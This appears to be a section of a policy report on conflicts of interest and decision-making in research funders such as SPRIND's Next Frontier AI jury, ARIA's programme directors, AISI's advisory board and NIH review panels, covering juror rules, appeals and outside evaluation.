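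An adviser who never sees an application can still affect who gets funded by helping to set the research priorities. AISI judged every proposal partly on its relevance to the project's priorities, and advisers may sincerely believe that their own approach matters most. Leaving the room when the board discusses a particular application would not remove this influence. A funder could ask advisers in advance whether their organisations plan to apply, and have other people write the priorities for the areas where they do.

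AISI could clear up most of the uncertainty by adding a line to its list of awards. For example:

> One member of the advisory board founded this organisation. He did not see the application or take part in the decision.

### SPRIND's jurors and its conflict rules

Some of SPRIND's ten jurors have other kinds of ties. Pim de Witte runs General Intuition, which SPRIND describes as a frontier AI research lab. His company could one day compete with a team in the challenge, hire its researchers or partner with it. Johannes Otterbach works for SPRIND as an investment adviser and, according to SPRIND, helped start the challenge and helps lead it. He probably knows more than most jurors about what is delaying the teams, but he has a reason to want the challenge to look successful. There is no public evidence that either man has judged a team unfairly.

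SPRIND's contracts with jurors in other competitions show how it deals with conflicts. Under SPRIND's *Jury Agreement* (2024), for a competition to build a digital identity wallet, a juror may have a conflict if she:

- is a relative or friend of an applicant
- has a business relationship with an applicant, or is starting one
- would gain directly from an applicant's selection, personally or professionally
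- has the same employer as an applicant
- works unusually closely with an applicant, for example on a joint project

The juror must report a possible conflict of interest immediately. SPRIND then decides whether the conflict is real and whether she may keep judging the applicants assigned to her. SPRIND's *Jury Agreement* (2026), for a software contest, has the same clause. Neither contract covers the Next Frontier AI jury, but the repeated wording suggests that SPRIND uses a standard form.

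These examples cover jurors who would gain from an applicant's success, but not a chief executive who might benefit if the jury stopped a promising competitor. SPRIND could still treat this as a conflict, because the list only gives examples. The 2024 agreement forbids jurors to pass on confidential information, but it does not expressly forbid them to use it in their own companies. A jury that includes company founders and executives needs a clear rule on both points.

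Under the agreement, jurors receive €1,000 per stage for expenses and no fee. People who can judge an AI company's research will usually have a better-paid job, often in the same industry. A funder that paid more could ask jurors to give up some outside work, though it would be unlikely to match an AI company's salaries.

SPRIND has a stricter rule for the AI "advocates" who publicise the programme, requiring them to have no active commercial conflict with its AI challenges or the teams it funds. This rule is easier to apply to advocates than to judges because many people can publicise a competition but few can judge one.

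A funder can also ask applicants to declare conflicts of interest. The *Terms & conditions* of the Manchester Prize, a UK government AI prize, require entrants to declare conflicts and agree with the organisers on how to deal with them. The organisers can disqualify an entrant over a conflict. If jurors and applicants both have to declare their ties, a juror who forgets or conceals one is more likely to be found out.

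### What SPRIND's contracts let a jury decide

SPRIND has described its AI jury both as assisting it and as determining "who stays in the race". Its contracts with teams in other competitions suggest how both could be true. The table shows who decides what under SPRIND's *Teilnahmevereinbarung* (2025), the participation agreement for a competition on stopping hostile drones. The last row comes from the jury agreements.

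| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which teams enter | Jury |
| Whether a second stage is worthwhile | Jury |
| Which teams SPRIND invites to the second stage | Jury |
| Whether there is enough money for a second stage | SPRIND |
| The detailed criteria and maximum award for the second stage | SPRIND |
| Whether a juror has a conflict of interest | SPRIND |

So the jury chose between teams, while SPRIND controlled the money and the rules. SPRIND could decline to hold the next stage, for example if it lacked funds. It could also do this if it disliked the jury's choice, but that would punish every team. It could affect a close vote by ruling that a juror had a conflict of interest, which is a reason to make such rulings before the jury knows how its members will vote.

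SPRIND's *Participation Agreement*, from a 2023 competition to improve open-source software, divides the main powers in a similar way. It also lets SPRIND end a team's contract for good cause, such as false information in the application or a failure to submit reports. The team must then repay what it received for that stage, except the money for work that is still of value to SPRIND.

The agreement for Next Frontier AI may differ. The drone competition paid each team at most €22,000 in its first stage, while the AI teams can receive €3 million, so both sides have more reason to negotiate. SPRIND told applicants to the AI challenge that the official call and the contracts would contain the final terms.

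Neither of the two older contracts gives a team the right to advance. A team dropped under similar terms in February 2027 could not demand a place just because it had met its milestones. The 2025 contract lets SPRIND change the detailed criteria between stages, as long as the same criteria apply to every team. This is useful in a fast-moving field, but a late change could still favour some teams. SPRIND could prevent this by announcing changes several months before the review.

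### One programme director or a board

ARIA gives the main decisions to individuals. Each programme director develops an idea for a programme, which the chief executive must approve, and then chooses the projects with advice from outside reviewers. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told MPs that he did not want ARIA's decisions "ultimately made by committee", because this would reduce the variety of the research. He described a reviewer who wanted to fund the most distinguished applicant in a field, and a director who instead chose a junior researcher because their idea fitted the programme better.

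Suppose 30% of qualified experts would back an unusual proposal. A single director then has a 30% chance of backing it. A jury of ten, drawn at random from qualified experts and needing at least six votes in favour, has a 5% chance of approving it. If an agency has eight directors who each consider the proposal independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will back it. A more conventional proposal, which 70% of experts would support, has a 70% chance of approval with one director and an 85% chance with the jury.

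Directors therefore let through more unusual proposals, including bad ones, because a bad proposal that 30% of experts like has the same chance as a good one with equal support. This is easier to justify if directors also stop projects that turn out badly. ARPA-E's directors selected disputed proposals but rarely ended projects early. Gur said that ARIA's directors review their projects every quarter, and that the first director to launch a programme had decided within six months to shut down two projects. ARIA was only three years old and Gur was defending its record, so his account is weak evidence of how well directors choose.

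Boards can choose teams quickly. In the drone competition, SPRIND's jury met on 11 and 12 August 2025, and the first stage was due to start on 15 August. SPRIND says selection takes less than six weeks on average across its challenges. A director has a greater advantage between reviews, because she can act on a problem in September when a jury might not meet until February. A funder with a jury could shorten this delay by letting two or three jurors make urgent decisions for the rest.

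A director is easier to hold responsible than a juror, who can say that the others outvoted her. But ARIA's directors serve for three to five years, and Gur himself was leaving after about three. He gave the example of messenger RNA vaccines, which became valuable about a decade after DARPA began funding the technology. If a programme takes that long to succeed or fail, its director will have left years before anyone can judge her choices.

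Conflicts of interest are also harder to handle with one director. When a juror steps aside, nine others can still vote, but anyone standing in for a director has to learn the programme first. ARIA's policy bars directors from funding projects they have a financial interest in or compete with. But in September 2025 ARIA had no rule against a departing director joining an organisation she had funded. Gur said a policy was in development and that directors would have to disclose job talks immediately and step aside from decisions about the organisation concerned.

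### When members should step aside

Excluding every juror with a tie to a team removes their knowledge along with their bias. If only two jurors understand robotics and one has worked with a robotics team, excluding her leaves the jury dependent on the other.

Disclosing an expert's bias is only a partial remedy. In the example based on Li's model, a funder that knows the expert has a bias of 2 also knows that the proposals she recommends are worth 12 on average, compared with 13 if she were impartial. The funder can trust her a little less, but it still cannot tell which of her recommendations are worth only 8 or 9 and should be turned down.

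One compromise for a juror who works on similar research is to let her answer factual questions in writing, with her tie to the applicants stated at the top, and have her leave before the discussion and vote. She could explain why a method might fail without arguing for or against the team. A juror who has a financial stake, or whose employer has applied, should not see the application at all, since she might gain from its contents as well as from the decision.

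Sometimes a member with a conflict of interest should leave the board, as Walter Orenstein did when he joined a donor to the pneumococcal commitment. If too many members have such conflicts, as on the Manhattan Project's S-1 Executive Committee, a second opinion from another group gives some protection.

Fixed terms are meant to stop the same people from controlling a field for too long. NIH's permanent reviewers serve for four years, but Li still found that they favoured work related to their own. Fixed terms therefore don't remove this kind of bias, though they can bring in people with different biases. One drawback is that new members need time to learn about the projects. Another is that an ARIA director near the end of her term has to look for a job, perhaps with an organisation she has funded.

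SPRIND's AI challenge lasts only two years, so a four-year limit on jurors' terms would make no difference. A greater risk is that jurors will defend the teams they chose. If SPRIND replaced three of the ten jurors before each review, the new jurors would have no earlier decision to defend. The other seven could tell them what the teams had promised.

### Reasons, appeals and outside evaluation

When Li studied NIH, it never published its scores, and it destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting. This let reviewers be frank without offending colleagues who might later judge their own applications. But outsiders could not check whether a particular reviewer kept favouring friends, and Li had only each committee's final score to work with.

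SPRIND's 2024 jury agreement also keeps the evaluation process confidential. A funder can protect individual jurors and still publish a short explanation of each decision, including any ties and how it dealt with them. It could seal the individual scores until the programme ends, then let researchers study them. Jurors may be a little less frank if they know this. An explanation of why a team lost could also put off its investors, so the funder should let the team decide whether to publish that part.

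ARIA has tried a more open approach in its programme on cooling the climate. It is exempt from freedom of information law, but it published the programme's proposals and contracts after the research met strong public opposition. It also set up an oversight committee of outside experts, who can see all project information and advise on which proposals to fund. They cannot stop a project, but they can publish their concerns at any time without permission. That power would help a board whose funder wanted it to soften a report, and some of NASA's board chairs said they had felt such pressure. However, members are less likely to speak out if they hope for future work from the funder, and publicity may come too late to prevent harm.

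A right of appeal is most useful for problems with the process, such as an undeclared conflict or a serious factual mistake, and much less useful for disputes about quality. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee would have accepted about 15% of the papers that the first rejected. If 100 rejected applicants could all ask a new panel to judge them again, about 15 might win even if neither panel had made a procedural mistake, so almost all of them would appeal.

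A four-week appeal would also take up about an eighth of SPRIND's eight-month second stage, and the agency would have to keep €8 million in reserve in case the appealing team won. SPRIND could shorten the appeals process by sending each team the jury's factual findings a week before the decision, so that the team can correct mistakes. NASA's boards already brief project leaders partly for this reason.

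Outside evaluators can find problems that a board or its funder has missed. An MP's questions to Gur revealed that there was no rule for departing directors, and Gur said he planned to have a policy ready for the next board meeting, about four weeks later. As with the audit of NASA's boards, the result was a promise of change, which is weaker evidence that scrutiny helps than improved decisions would be.

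Li's method shows how an evaluator could test the decisions themselves. She found that some NIH committees performed consistently better than others, which the agency could not have learned by looking only at the projects it funded. SPRIND could keep its records on every shortlisted applicant and ask an independent researcher to compare the winners with the rejected teams after five years. Many of the rejected teams would have had less money, so the comparison would have to allow for that. But if several of them had built successful companies on approaches that no juror knew well, SPRIND would have good reason to appoint a different mix of jurors next time.
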